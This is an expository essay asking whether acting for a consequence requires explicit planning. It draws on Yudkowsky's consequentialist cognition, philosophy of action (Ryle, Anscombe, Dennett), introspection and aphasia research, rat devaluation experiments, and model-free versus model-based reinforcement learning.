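# Does consequentialist behaviour have to be explicit? Implicit planning in people, animals and learned systems

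## What does it mean to act for the sake of a consequence?

Consequentialist cognition means choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes and a preference among those outcomes. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In one of his examples, people go to the airport so that they will be in Oxford some hours later, not because they like airports. The idea is harder to apply when the one acting is not a person.

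A traveller heading to the airport, a rat running a maze it has learned and a young spider building its first web are all doing something that benefits them later, and in each case the benefit helps explain why they do it. The traveller can tell a friend what the trip to the airport is for. The rat can't tell anyone anything, although for all an onlooker knows, it anticipates the food pellets as it runs. The spider's web will catch flies for it to eat, but it has never eaten from a web before. Serious people have held views that imply that only the traveller acts because of the outcome, that the traveller and perhaps the rat do, or that all three do.

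### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky set out his definition in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a website of technical explanations. A consequentialist, in his sense, does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y to the alternatives. A summary of the same article on Arbital splits this into four requirements:

1. The system can predict, or at least guess, the outcomes of different actions.
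2. It has some way of ranking those outcomes.
3. It searches for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high.
4. It outputs the actions it finds.

The third requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a baggage handler knows he can get to Oxford from the airport and would quite like to be there, but drives to the airport every morning because he works there. He has the forecast and the preference, but neither is the reason for his drive. On Yudkowsky's definition, he does not go to the airport in order to be in Oxford, even if he ends up on a plane.

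A ranking of outcomes is enough only when forecasts are certain. Yudkowsky adds that they usually aren't, so a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*). Suppose a train will certainly get the traveller to Oxford tomorrow, while a standby ticket gives a 70 per cent chance of arriving tonight and a 30 per cent chance of never arriving. If arriving tonight scores 10, tomorrow 8 and never 0, the train has the higher expected utility, 8 against 7. If tomorrow scores 5 instead, the standby ticket is better, 7 against 5, even though the three outcomes are still ranked in the same order.

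This leaves open how the search runs. A chess program may work forwards, trying a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those. A person may work backwards from the result she wants to what would cause it, then to what would cause that, until she reaches something she can do today. Yudkowsky calls this backward chaining and treats it as one of the ways to solve the problem.

Under this definition, a system can also be a consequentialist about one subject and not another. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist only about chess moves. Humans can link one domain to another. In Yudkowsky's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives the car to the supermarket for milk. So asking whether a rat, or anything else, is a consequentialist is usually too coarse, since it might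 forecast some things and not others.

The name is unfortunate because moral philosophers already use "consequentialism" for a theory about which acts are right. Versions of that theory differ in how they rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Benthamite utilitarianism, which ranks them by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned, with ethical egoism, which ranks them by how good they are for the agent. Consequentialist cognition, by contrast, is about how a system actually chooses. A burglar can use it to plan a break-in whatever his moral views, while a utilitarian who keeps her promises out of habit may not be using it at that moment. Even within ethics, the theory is distinct from the practice of working out consequences. *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends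 explicit analysis of consequences as one of several lenses on a decision and warns that calculations about a hypothetical future are very easy to get wrong.

### Acting as if for the future

Yudkowsky was using "consequentialism" in a psychological sense at least as early as his essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, which MinibearRex (2011) dated to 13 November 2007 when introducing a rerun of the old posts. MinibearRex's summary says that DNA learns from consequences that actually happened, while a brain can imagine consequences, a contrast that recurs in later writing.

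Yudkowsky later used a separate term, pseudoconsequentialist, for systems on the wrong side of that contrast. Arbital applies it to a system that behaves in some ways as though it picked actions for the futures they lead to, "without using an explicit cognitive model and explicit forecasts". His clearest example is a program learning to play Pong, the early video game in which a paddle knocks a ball back across a screen. The program learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries things and training strengthens whatever came before a win. After enough games it plays well, but it might only be repeating what won before, with nothing in it that predicts what would happen if it moved the paddle to a particular place.

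Two terms help in saying what such a program has and what it may lack. A *policy* is the rule, learned or innate, that takes a system from its situation to its action. Everything that acts in a regular way has one in this sense, including a thermostat. A *world model* is internal information about what follows from what, which the system can use to predict the results of its actions. A rat that has stored "left, right, right, left" has a policy for the maze. A rat that has stored how the corridors connect and where the pellets lie has a world model, and can work out the turns from it. In a maze that never changes, the two rats may run exactly the same route. (Yudkowsky also uses "policy" for the options a reasoner chooses between, as when he has an agent compare the policies of improving itself and leaving itself alone. The narrower use is the helpful one here.)

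Yudkowsky argues that we can say the Pong program moves its paddle *because* it will win, even if nothing in it looks ahead. The world it plays in stays roughly constant, so moves that won before will win again, and an observer can treat the coming win as though it caused the earlier move. He calls this "pseudo-backwards-causation", although the real causes are all in the past. The same reasoning applies to spiders, with natural selection in place of training, and he considers it a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey.

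The rat doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Yudkowsky describes it as executing a policy, a series of turns that its nervous system reinforced because of where they led last time, which makes it sound like the Pong program. But he also includes it in a list that starts with the airport traveller and contains butterflies and air conditioners, to illustrate how common consequentialism is. The list deliberately mixes real consequentialism with imitations of it. His point is that most of the complex order on Earth comes from one or the other, and this doesn't depend on which one the rat is.

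The term "implicit consequentialism", which might seem the natural name for the imitation, has had two incompatible uses on the same website. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, uses it for something else in *Implicit consequentialism*. He imagines a machine whose every action is the one its user would have ordered. If the user chooses by consequences, the machine in effect does too. If she would want to be in Oxford by evening, it books the flight. The machine adds no new goal, and nobody had to specify one for it, because all the reasoning about ends happens in the user's head, so "implicit" here means roughly "borrowed". Christiano, who last edited the article in February 2016, presents this as the best case for building AI that way, then immediately gives reasons to doubt that real systems would fit it. Such a machine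 might be optimising for something internally, and its makers have optimised the machine itself.

An anonymous commenter on Christiano's article objects to his term, having wanted to use it for something else. In what the commenter considers implicit consequentialism, a process that optimises for Y also ends up optimising for X, if X varies and affects Y, even though nothing represents the link between them. In Pong, for example, Y could be winning points and X keeping the paddle level with the ball. Training that rewards only points will still produce a paddle that follows the ball. In the explicit kind, the system has a model in which X matters for Y, forms a goal about X for that reason, and looks for ways to achieve it. The commenter gives natural selection as an example of the implicit kind and humans as an example of the explicit kind, and suggests calling Christiano's idea "proxy consequentialism"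 instead.

Christiano's use concerns where a goal comes from, while the comment's concerns whether anything in the system represents how to reach it. A machine could inherit its goal from its user and still do a lot of its own forecasting to achieve it.

### Three meanings of "explicit"

Much now depends on what "explicit" means. Yudkowsky uses the word twice in one clause without defining it, and it can mean at least three things.

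"Explicit" can mean *put into words*, as when a traveller thinks or mutters, "If I leave by nine I'll be in Oxford for dinner." Yudkowsky can't have meant this. One of his examples of consequentialism on Arbital is a person throwing a ball in the direction that her cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, predicts will knock a can off a stump, and nobody puts the output of a cerebellum into words.

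"Explicit" can mean *represented internally*, meaning that some state inside the system stands for the outcome and helps produce the action. The forecast behind the throw would be explicit in this sense, as would a position that a chess program stores while it evaluates a move.

"Explicit" can also mean *built in by a designer*, as goals were in early AI programs. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes how classical systems represented an agent's goals as desired states, while programmers worked out by hand which actions would reduce a given difference between the present state and the desired one. The usual example is the General Problem Solver, written by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s, whose goal anyone could find by reading the program.

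*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) argues that the third meaning doesn't imply the second, though people often assume it does: a system doesn't necessarily represent a goal just because a programmer has written it down. If we make a mark in a computer's memory and declare that it stands for a chess piece, we show only that it stands for a chess piece *for us*. A thermostat's strip of bonded metals bends with the temperature, and we read the bend as a temperature, but that doesn't make it a representation for the thermostat. The argument extends to programs documented in terms of "desires" and "intentions". The makers of such a program may say it has an intention when it picks a recipe from a library because the recipe is marked as suiting a goal. On this argument, that description doesn't show that the program represents anything. Philosophers disagree about how much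 more a state must do before it represents something for the system itself, and anyone who requires an internal forecast has to address that question too.

Even if no designer programmed a system to represent outcomes, it might have learned to do so. It could therefore also be wrong to infer from the system's design alone that it doesn't represent them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known example of a goal that is explicit in none of the three senses. His "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977) reviews Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, which argues that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain. Dennett recalled a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who had complained of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent who believed it could count on chasing that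 queen around the board. But Dennett observed that nothing in the program amounted to the instruction "I should get my queen out early", and that the tendency emerged from the rest of the program's workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage in its entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*.

Suppose a chess program scores a position partly by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of the board attacks many squares, so moves that bring the queen out score well, and the program tends to play them. Nobody wrote down bringing the queen out as an aim, and no part of the program stores it as one.

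Fodor took the example seriously because, as he read it, the program was already acting on a belief about queens, not just holding one it might act on later, and yet the belief could not be found anywhere in the program. The standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, separates a program's rules from its data. The data, such as the board and the pieces, must be represented as symbols because the rules operate on them. The rules don't have to be, and some can't be, because any computing device needs at least some rules built into its wiring. "Get the queen out early" would then be a rule that the program follows without consulting it, or an effect of several such rules.

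A program like this may forecast well, looking several moves ahead and comparing the positions it finds. It would then represent its forecasts but not the aim that people ascribe to it. The question of whether a system "explicitly" pursues an outcome may therefore have one answer for the forecast and another for the goal.

### Four answers

The proposed requirements for acting for the sake of a consequence fall into four groups. The *verbal requirement* is that the system must reason about outcomes in words, aloud or silently. The *internal requirement* is that a forecast of outcomes must occur inside the system and guide its choice, even if the system can't report the forecast.

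On the *behavioural view*, a system acts for the sake of a consequence if treating it as a pursuer of outcomes is the best way to predict what it will do, whatever its internal workings. Dennett is the obvious source of this view. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes his procedure, which is to work out what a rational agent in that position ought to believe and want, then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett thinks doubts about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because his definition does not include that claim. Computer scientists often take a similar attitude. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that most AI researchers take a pragmatic, behaviouristic approach to intelligence, though it is describing their approach to intelligence in general,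 not to acting for the sake of a consequence.

Very strong chess players illustrate the behavioural view. An observer can't predict such a player's next move, but can predict with some confidence that it will help the player win. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a weak program can be described in terms like "it likes to move its pawn", but that such descriptions stop fitting as play passes the human level, until only "it makes the moves that win" is always accurate. The queen in Dennett's example is the same kind of quirk as the pawn. An opponent can exploit it because the program shows it whether or not it helps. Eric Rogstad, commenting on Arbital, was not sure about the argument. He imagined two superhuman programs, one daring and one defensive, whose styles an expert could always tell apart while losing to both.

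Finally, on the *historical view*, behaviour is for the sake of an outcome if it exists because similar behaviour brought about that kind of outcome in the past. Past outcomes therefore really do cause present behaviour, whereas in Yudkowsky's pseudo-backwards-causation a future outcome only appears to.

| Answer | The traveller | The rat in the maze | The spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal requirement | Yes, if she reasoned it out in words | No | No |
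| Internal requirement | Yes, if a forecast of Oxford guided her | Only if it forecasts the pellets and the forecast guides its turns | Only if it forecasts the prey and the forecast guides its building |
| Behavioural view | Yes | Yes, if "it is after the pellets" predicts its running better than a list of turns | Yes, if "it is out to catch prey" predicts its building better than a list of movements |
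| Historical view | Yes, if she goes because such trips worked before | Yes, if the pellets reinforced the turns | Yes, if webs that fed its ancestors are why it builds |

The answer for the traveller is yes in every row, but for a different reason each time, and one reason can hold without another. If she has never flown before and nobody has told her what airports are for, she might still work it out from a map and a timetable. The answers in the first three rows would still be yes. On the historical view, a yes would have to rest on other past successes, perhaps her long experience of reading timetables and turning up on time.

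## Must a person put the plan into words?

The requirement that a plan be put into words looks most plausible for someone like the traveller, who may have talked herself through the trip before leaving. If even people can plan without words, there is little reason to require words of anything else.

People who think words matter to planning could mean several things. They could mean that words are *necessary*, so that nobody without them could choose an action for its predicted outcome. They could mean that words *extend* planning by making longer or less familiar plans possible. Or they could mean that words *report* planning, so that what people say about their choices is a good guide to how they made them. The verbal requirement depends on the first claim. Words could extend planning even if much of it happens without them, and people could be bad at reporting their plans even if they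 made every plan in words.

### Ryle's regress

The best-known argument that words aren't necessary comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the agent inwardly considers some proposition about how to act. On that doctrine, a good cook consults a recipe in her head and her hands then carry it out. Ryle's objection runs as follows:

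1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of considering what to do guides it.
2. Considering what to do is itself an act, and people can do it well or badly. They might, for example, dwell on a rule that has nothing to do with their problem.
3. By step 1, then, intelligent considering needs another intelligent act of considering to guide it.
4. The same goes for that act, and so on forever, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

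Ryle compares this to borrowing, where nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money to start with. Since people do act intelligently, the supposition in step 1 must be false.

Ryle finds another regress between thinking and acting. A weak chess player might learn to recite every maxim a strong player knows and still play badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle gives himself as an example of the same gap, since he often fills and lights his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less.

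A defender of the verbal requirement can escape the regress in the numbered steps by saying that the traveller acts for the sake of being in Oxford only if a worded thought about Oxford comes first, but that the thought itself doesn't have to be for the sake of anything. It may simply occur to the traveller. But some wordless process must then have brought up the right thought at the right moment and turned it into action, so the defender needs a reason why a wordless process couldn't do the forecasting as well. Still, the regress doesn't prove that it can. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the argument with instructions for using a screwdriver and concludes only that people must be able to use *some* skills without such guidance, and planning a journey might not be one of them.

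Ryle also rejected the fallback claim that a skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly". He argued that a fool could have the same implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. This looks like a problem for the internal requirement too, since it also relies on something unspoken. Ryle considered a proposal very close to a world model, that skilled people know what results tend to follow from what actions. He answered that a man could accept any number of these generalisations and still be unable to cook or drive, and that a girl could cook well without ever having considered one.

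Ryle is right about the man, but Yudkowsky's definition already allows for that case, because a world model does nothing until something searches it for an action. The girl is a weaker example. She may never have considered the proposition that a sauce will curdle if it boils, but something in her may still predict the curdling and make her turn down the heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes the similar point that Ryle's argument doesn't rule out the view that inner states of grasping propositions make some acts intelligent. The regress needs the earlier event to be something a person does intelligently or stupidly, so a prediction that simply happens in the brain doesn't need another prediction before it.

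### Anscombe on the order in an action

Ryle objected that Aristotle's practical syllogism, an argument that leads from an aim to an action, couldn't explain intelligent conduct, because people would have to do that reasoning intelligently too. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe reads Aristotle in a way that avoids this objection.

Her main example is a man working a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, and ask why again after each answer, we learn that he is pumping contaminated water, that he is pumping it to fill the tank of a house, and that he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, notes that these answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning from end to means. Someone planning the murder would start with the deaths and work back to the pump handle, which is the backward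 chaining that Yudkowsky describes.

Anscombe held that the practical syllogism sets out this order, which is there in the action whether or not the man went through it in his head. She thought it would usually be absurd to read the syllogism as a record of mental events. Her table of contents lists the "uselessness of an introspective explanation of intention", and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, has a section heading stating that no "extra features" accompany intentional actions. On this view, silently telling himself about the poison would be a separate act, and the man could poison the household on purpose without it.

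The difficulty is that this kind of order is easy to find. A spider moves its legs to lay thread, lays thread to make a web and makes a web to catch flies. We can give a sensible answer to "Why?" at every step. If nothing has to run through the agent's mind, it is hard to see how the man differs from the spider. Anscombe's answer is that the man knows what he is doing and why without observing himself. Frey (2023) gives thought an even larger role, arguing that the agent's practical thought and reasoning typically make the parts of an action into a whole. Without that thought, there would be arm movements and some deaths, but the man would not be poisoning anyone on purpose.

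Anscombe has a good case against requiring an inner monologue. But she was explaining what makes an action intentional, not how the man in her example came to choose the pump over a knife, so her account doesn't settle whether he needed an internal forecast. It also relies on people's ability to say why they are doing what they do, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about the causes of their choices.

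### How well people report their choices

The standard evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey and judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

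In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name things like a detergent. On average, learning the pairs doubled the chance of the related answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what could plausibly have caused them, and that they get it right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

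Picking stockings involves little planning, but Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that comes closer to planning, published by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Some of them had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people said it had helped.

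But they could report the forecast itself. One of them explained that he had realised the cord would swing if he fastened a weight to it. He had predicted the outcome of an action, and he acted on that prediction. They were wrong about where the idea had come from, but people can know what a plan is for without knowing what prompted it. A traveller who doesn't know why Oxford came to mind this morning can still be right that she is going to the airport to get there. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the usual reading of the stocking experiment, arguing that people who think it discredits introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

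The experiments are also limited because Nisbett and Wilson, as they admit, chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that they themselves were no better at predicting what would influence people. Their article became a classic, but almost thirty years later no research programme was continuing the work, according to *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006).

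All of this suggests that people's verbal reports of their planning are unreliable, at least where the causes are subtle. It tells us less about whether planning requires words. But Maier's subjects did get from a moving cord to a plan, apparently without saying anything to themselves that they could remember.

### Deciding at a fire

Professionals who must act within seconds are good subjects for studying planning without much inner speech. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about incidents that had tested them. Each officer told the story from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find the points where he could have acted differently.

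The researchers found 156 such points. At 127 of them, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually worked, without considering anything else. Officers compared options at only 18 points according to the paper's table, or 16 according to its discussion section, and had to invent an option at 11. The officers estimated that 132 of the decisions took them less than a minute each.

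Experts can plan without comparing options, because comparison is only one way of using a forecast. Some of the officers had used forecasts to test one option at a time. One of them arrived at a highway overpass where a woman had jumped and was dangling on the metal supports of a sign, with two of his crew holding her arms and legs. He thought of the standard harness, which attaches from the front. She was face down, and when he imagined moving her into position he realised that it would endanger both her and the crew. He then considered a rescue strap and rejected it for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough. In less than a minute he had settled on the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind, and ordered one brought out.

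The officer never weighed two options against each other, but he predicted what would happen with the ones he considered and used those predictions to decide, so this was planning in the full sense. The plan went wrong because ladder belts are made for firefighters in thick coats and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Another officer had to free an unconscious driver from a crashed car. He imagined lifting the driver out through the roof, including the angle and how to support his back, and ran through it at least twice before giving the order.

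Klein and colleagues describe these forecasts as images, but they can't show that no words accompanied the images, because their evidence is what officers remembered of their own thinking, sometimes years later. They knew about Nisbett and Wilson's criticisms of self-reports and treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as a direct view of the mind. They also looked for deliberate comparisons first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, so the interviews probably didn't exaggerate how often officers relied on recognition. The coding is weaker, because nobody formally checked whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. The researchers also sometimes had to suggest alternatives themselves before they could count something as a decision.

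For most of the 127 familiar cases, it is unclear whether the officer forecast anything. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with less effect than he expected. The house became very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement below them. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally would. We can't tell from his account whether he forecast disaster without putting it into words or retreated out of habit when the signs were strange.

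### Planning after language is lost

If planning requires words, people who lose their language should also lose the ability to plan. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke.

Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia, who had lost most of his grammar, could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes a similar case, PH, whose grammar was severely impaired. PH did almost perfectly on tasks that required working out what someone with a mistaken belief would think. He also passed a harder, wordless task about what one person thinks another person believes.

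*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had damaged much of the brain's language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and in writing S.A. named 24 out of 60 and P.R. named 2. Both could still understand events shown in pictures. S.A. may be the man Varley and Siegal studied, who has the same initials. If so, the evidence comes from fewer people than it seems to. In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued from evidence of this kind that language is mainly a tool for communication, not for thought.

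Even one clear case of planning without words would challenge the view that words are necessary, but these cases fall slightly short of that. Understanding an event or a mistaken belief involves working out what follows from what, as planning does, but nobody in these tasks had to choose an action to bring something about. S.A. and P.R. had also lost their grammar but could still match words to pictures and recognise synonyms, so they could have been using single words silently. The evidence is therefore strong against the idea that planning needs inner *sentences*, but weaker against the idea that it needs any words at all.

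Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that the evidence supports Fodor's language of thought. If Fodor is right, people plan in sentence-like symbols, but not in English or any other language they speak. A plan in those symbols would meet the internal requirement but not the verbal one.

Larger studies have found more difficulty with reasoning in people with aphasia. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia to 23 without. In one task, Picture Arrangement, patients put pictures in order to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 34.8 per cent on average and the others 60.8 per cent, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the brain injury.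 In Picture Completion, which required less reasoning, patients spotted what was missing from a drawing. The groups scored 49.0 and 68.5 per cent, a difference that was not significant after the same adjustments. The researchers don't think the patients with aphasia misunderstood the instructions, because those patients managed the easy trials at the start.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, but their results support this only weakly. Brain injuries in the aphasia group were on average more than four times as large as in the comparison group, which is a large difference to adjust for statistically. By the norms for their age, only five of the 37 patients with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging pictures, while seven were impaired at completing them, even though completing pictures is supposed to take less reasoning. Speech comprehension correlated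 only weakly with picture arrangement (0.27).

A group's lower average can support the claim that words extend planning, but it can't show that words are necessary, because some members of the group may do well. The same applies to *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (2025), which studied 14 people whose language was deteriorating through disease. They did worse than healthy people at judging stories about false beliefs in wordless videos, and their ability to produce grammatical sentences best predicted their performance.

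### What words might add

Adults with aphasia had years of language before they lost it, which could have helped them learn to reason. Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman they call Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and had almost no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She learned only a limited amount after that. She did well on a number of tasks involving shapes and space but much worse on those that required reasoning, including Picture Arrangement. This fits the idea that language helps to build reasoning. But someone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people could have taught her, so her case can't separate the effect of inner speech from the effect of instruction.

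More direct evidence on planning comes from children, who often talk themselves through problems. In research that Baldo and colleagues review, children who made more comments to guide themselves did better on the Tower of London, a puzzle that involves moving coloured balls between pegs to match a pattern, ideally after planning the moves. Other studies found that children talk to themselves more when a task is hard. By 14 to 17, they report using inner speech instead. None of this proves that the talking helps, since children who plan well may also be more inclined to talk. A better test would be to interfere with their self-talk, for instance by making them repeat a syllable, and see whether their planning gets worse.

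Words could help in at least two ways. A person can hold a phrase in mind while working on another part of a problem, and Baldo and colleagues suggest that this verbal working memory is part of the explanation. Words can also tell people about outcomes they have never seen. A gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October won't see flowers until spring, so she would take a long time to connect the two by trial and error, but a neighbour can explain the connection in a sentence.

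The gardener also illustrates a more sceptical view, that people have no general inner faculty for making long-term plans. On this view, they learn behaviours from others, and these look like planning because cultures tend to keep and copy behaviour that works. The gardener plants bulbs in October because other gardeners do. A school-leaver compares universities because people her age do, or because she wants to be the kind of person who does, without having worked out that a degree will serve her goals. The view is only about long-term plans. People can still be good at dealing with their immediate surroundings, so the officer with the ladder belt is not a counterexample.

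It is probably true of a lot of what people call planning, but the evidence is mostly introspective, and if people are as bad at identifying the causes of their choices as Nisbett and Wilson believe, they could be wrong about this too. The view also fails to separate where a behaviour came from and what makes someone do it now. The gardener may have learned from her neighbour when to plant bulbs and still use what she learned to predict what her garden will look like in April. If she would leave the bulbs in the shed on hearing that she had to move house in March, the forecast is part of why she plants them. If she would plant them anyway, simply because it's October, she isn't planting them for the flowers, even if she would say that she is.

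## What would show that an action was chosen for its predicted outcome?

We can learn something about why the gardener plants her bulbs by changing how much she values the flowers, or whether planting still produces them, and seeing what she does. This doesn't require asking her anything, so the same approach works on a rat.

To test whether an animal chose an action for its predicted outcome, experimenters change something after the animal has learned the task and watch what it does before it can learn from the new consequences. Without such a change, a rat that expects sugar when it presses a lever and a rat that only repeats what worked before will both keep pressing.

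### Learning a maze without a reward

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an early experiment on this problem in 1930. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day and made fewer errors each day. The second never found food and kept making many errors. The third found food only from day 11, and its errors fell sharply on day 12, as shown in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, one meal was enough for these rats to catch up with those that had found food every day.

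Tolman concluded that the rats had already been forming a "cognitive map" of the maze and started to use it once there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) notes that it cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which animals come to repeat actions that were followed by a reward. Day 12 is especially hard to explain as the simple strengthening of past actions. On day 11 the rats were still taking wrong turns on their way to the food, so a process that strengthened whatever came before the food would have strengthened many of those wrong turns too.

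The experiment is good evidence that rats can acquire something like a world model before they have any use for it, but weaker evidence that they consult one to choose their turns. Leaving the maze might have been mildly rewarding even without food, in which case the unfed rats had some reward to learn from. And a rat, like the baggage handler, may have knowledge that it doesn't use to choose its route.

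### Making the reward worthless

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues use a stricter standard, counting an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to what it causes and to the outcome's current value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its present needs.

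An experimenter can test whether a rat is sensitive to what its action causes by starting to deliver food just as often when the rat doesn't press a lever as when it does. Food still follows many of the presses, but pressing no longer affects how often food arrives, so a rat that tracks causes should press less. But the rat has to experience the new arrangement to learn about it, and it could be slowly adjusting a habit during that time. Changing the value of the outcome avoids this problem because the experimenter can do it away from the lever.

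Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters commonly create such an aversion by making the animal nauseous with lithium chloride after it eats the food. When the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the control group did.

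The control group makes this convincing. Both groups had acquired an aversion to a food they knew from the same training, so any sluggishness from nausea, or dislike of the box where they had eaten the food, should have affected both groups. The result was the same in one experiment where the two foods came on separate days and in another where they alternated strictly within each session. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining difference between the groups was whether pressing the lever had produced the food that the rat now disliked.

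None of the rats had ever pressed the lever and then received a food it found disgusting. A rat in the experimental group had learned at the lever that pressing produced a certain food, and had learned elsewhere that the food was bad. To press less when it returned to the lever, it had to combine these two facts. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) likewise concludes that the result is what we should expect if the rat's knowledge that pressing causes the pellet influences its pressing.

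### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science behind the Pong program, makes the contrast exact. A *model-free* learner stores a number, Q, for each action, and adjusts it each time it takes the action:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward and the stored value. The learner doesn't store what the reward was, only how good it turned out to be. (The term describes what this rule stores. Whether a large neural network trained by such a rule might develop a model of its own is a separate question.)

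A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it needs it:

V(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

This is the expected utility formula that Yudkowsky uses, with U standing for what each outcome *o* is worth at the moment of choice.

Suppose a lever always gives a rat sucrose worth 10 to it, while a chain always gives it pellets worth 6. After long training, a model-based learner and a model-free learner both value the lever at 10 and the chain at 6, so both press the lever. The experimenter then makes the sucrose worthless by pairing it with illness in another cage. The model-based learner recomputes the lever's value as 1 × 0 = 0 and the chain's as 1 × 6 = 6, so it pulls the chain at the first opportunity. The model-free learner hasn't pressed the lever in the meantime, so it still has 10 stored for the lever and keeps pressing it.

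If the lever keeps delivering the worthless sucrose and α is 0.2, the stored value changes as follows:

- After one delivery, it is 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8.
- After two, it is 8 + 0.2 × (0 − 8) = 6.4.
- After three, it is 6.4 + 0.2 × (0 − 6.4) = 5.12, which is below 6, so the learner switches to the chain.

The stored value after *n* deliveries is 10 × (1 − α)ⁿ. A slow learner (α = 0.05) switches after ten deliveries, and a fast one (α = 0.5) switches after the first.

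The real test delivers no rewards, so the rat can't learn at the lever that the food has become bad. If the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had received the food, a fast-learning model-free rat could have tasted it, found it disgusting and quickly stopped pressing. An experimenter who counted presses over several minutes might then have mistaken that rat for a planner.

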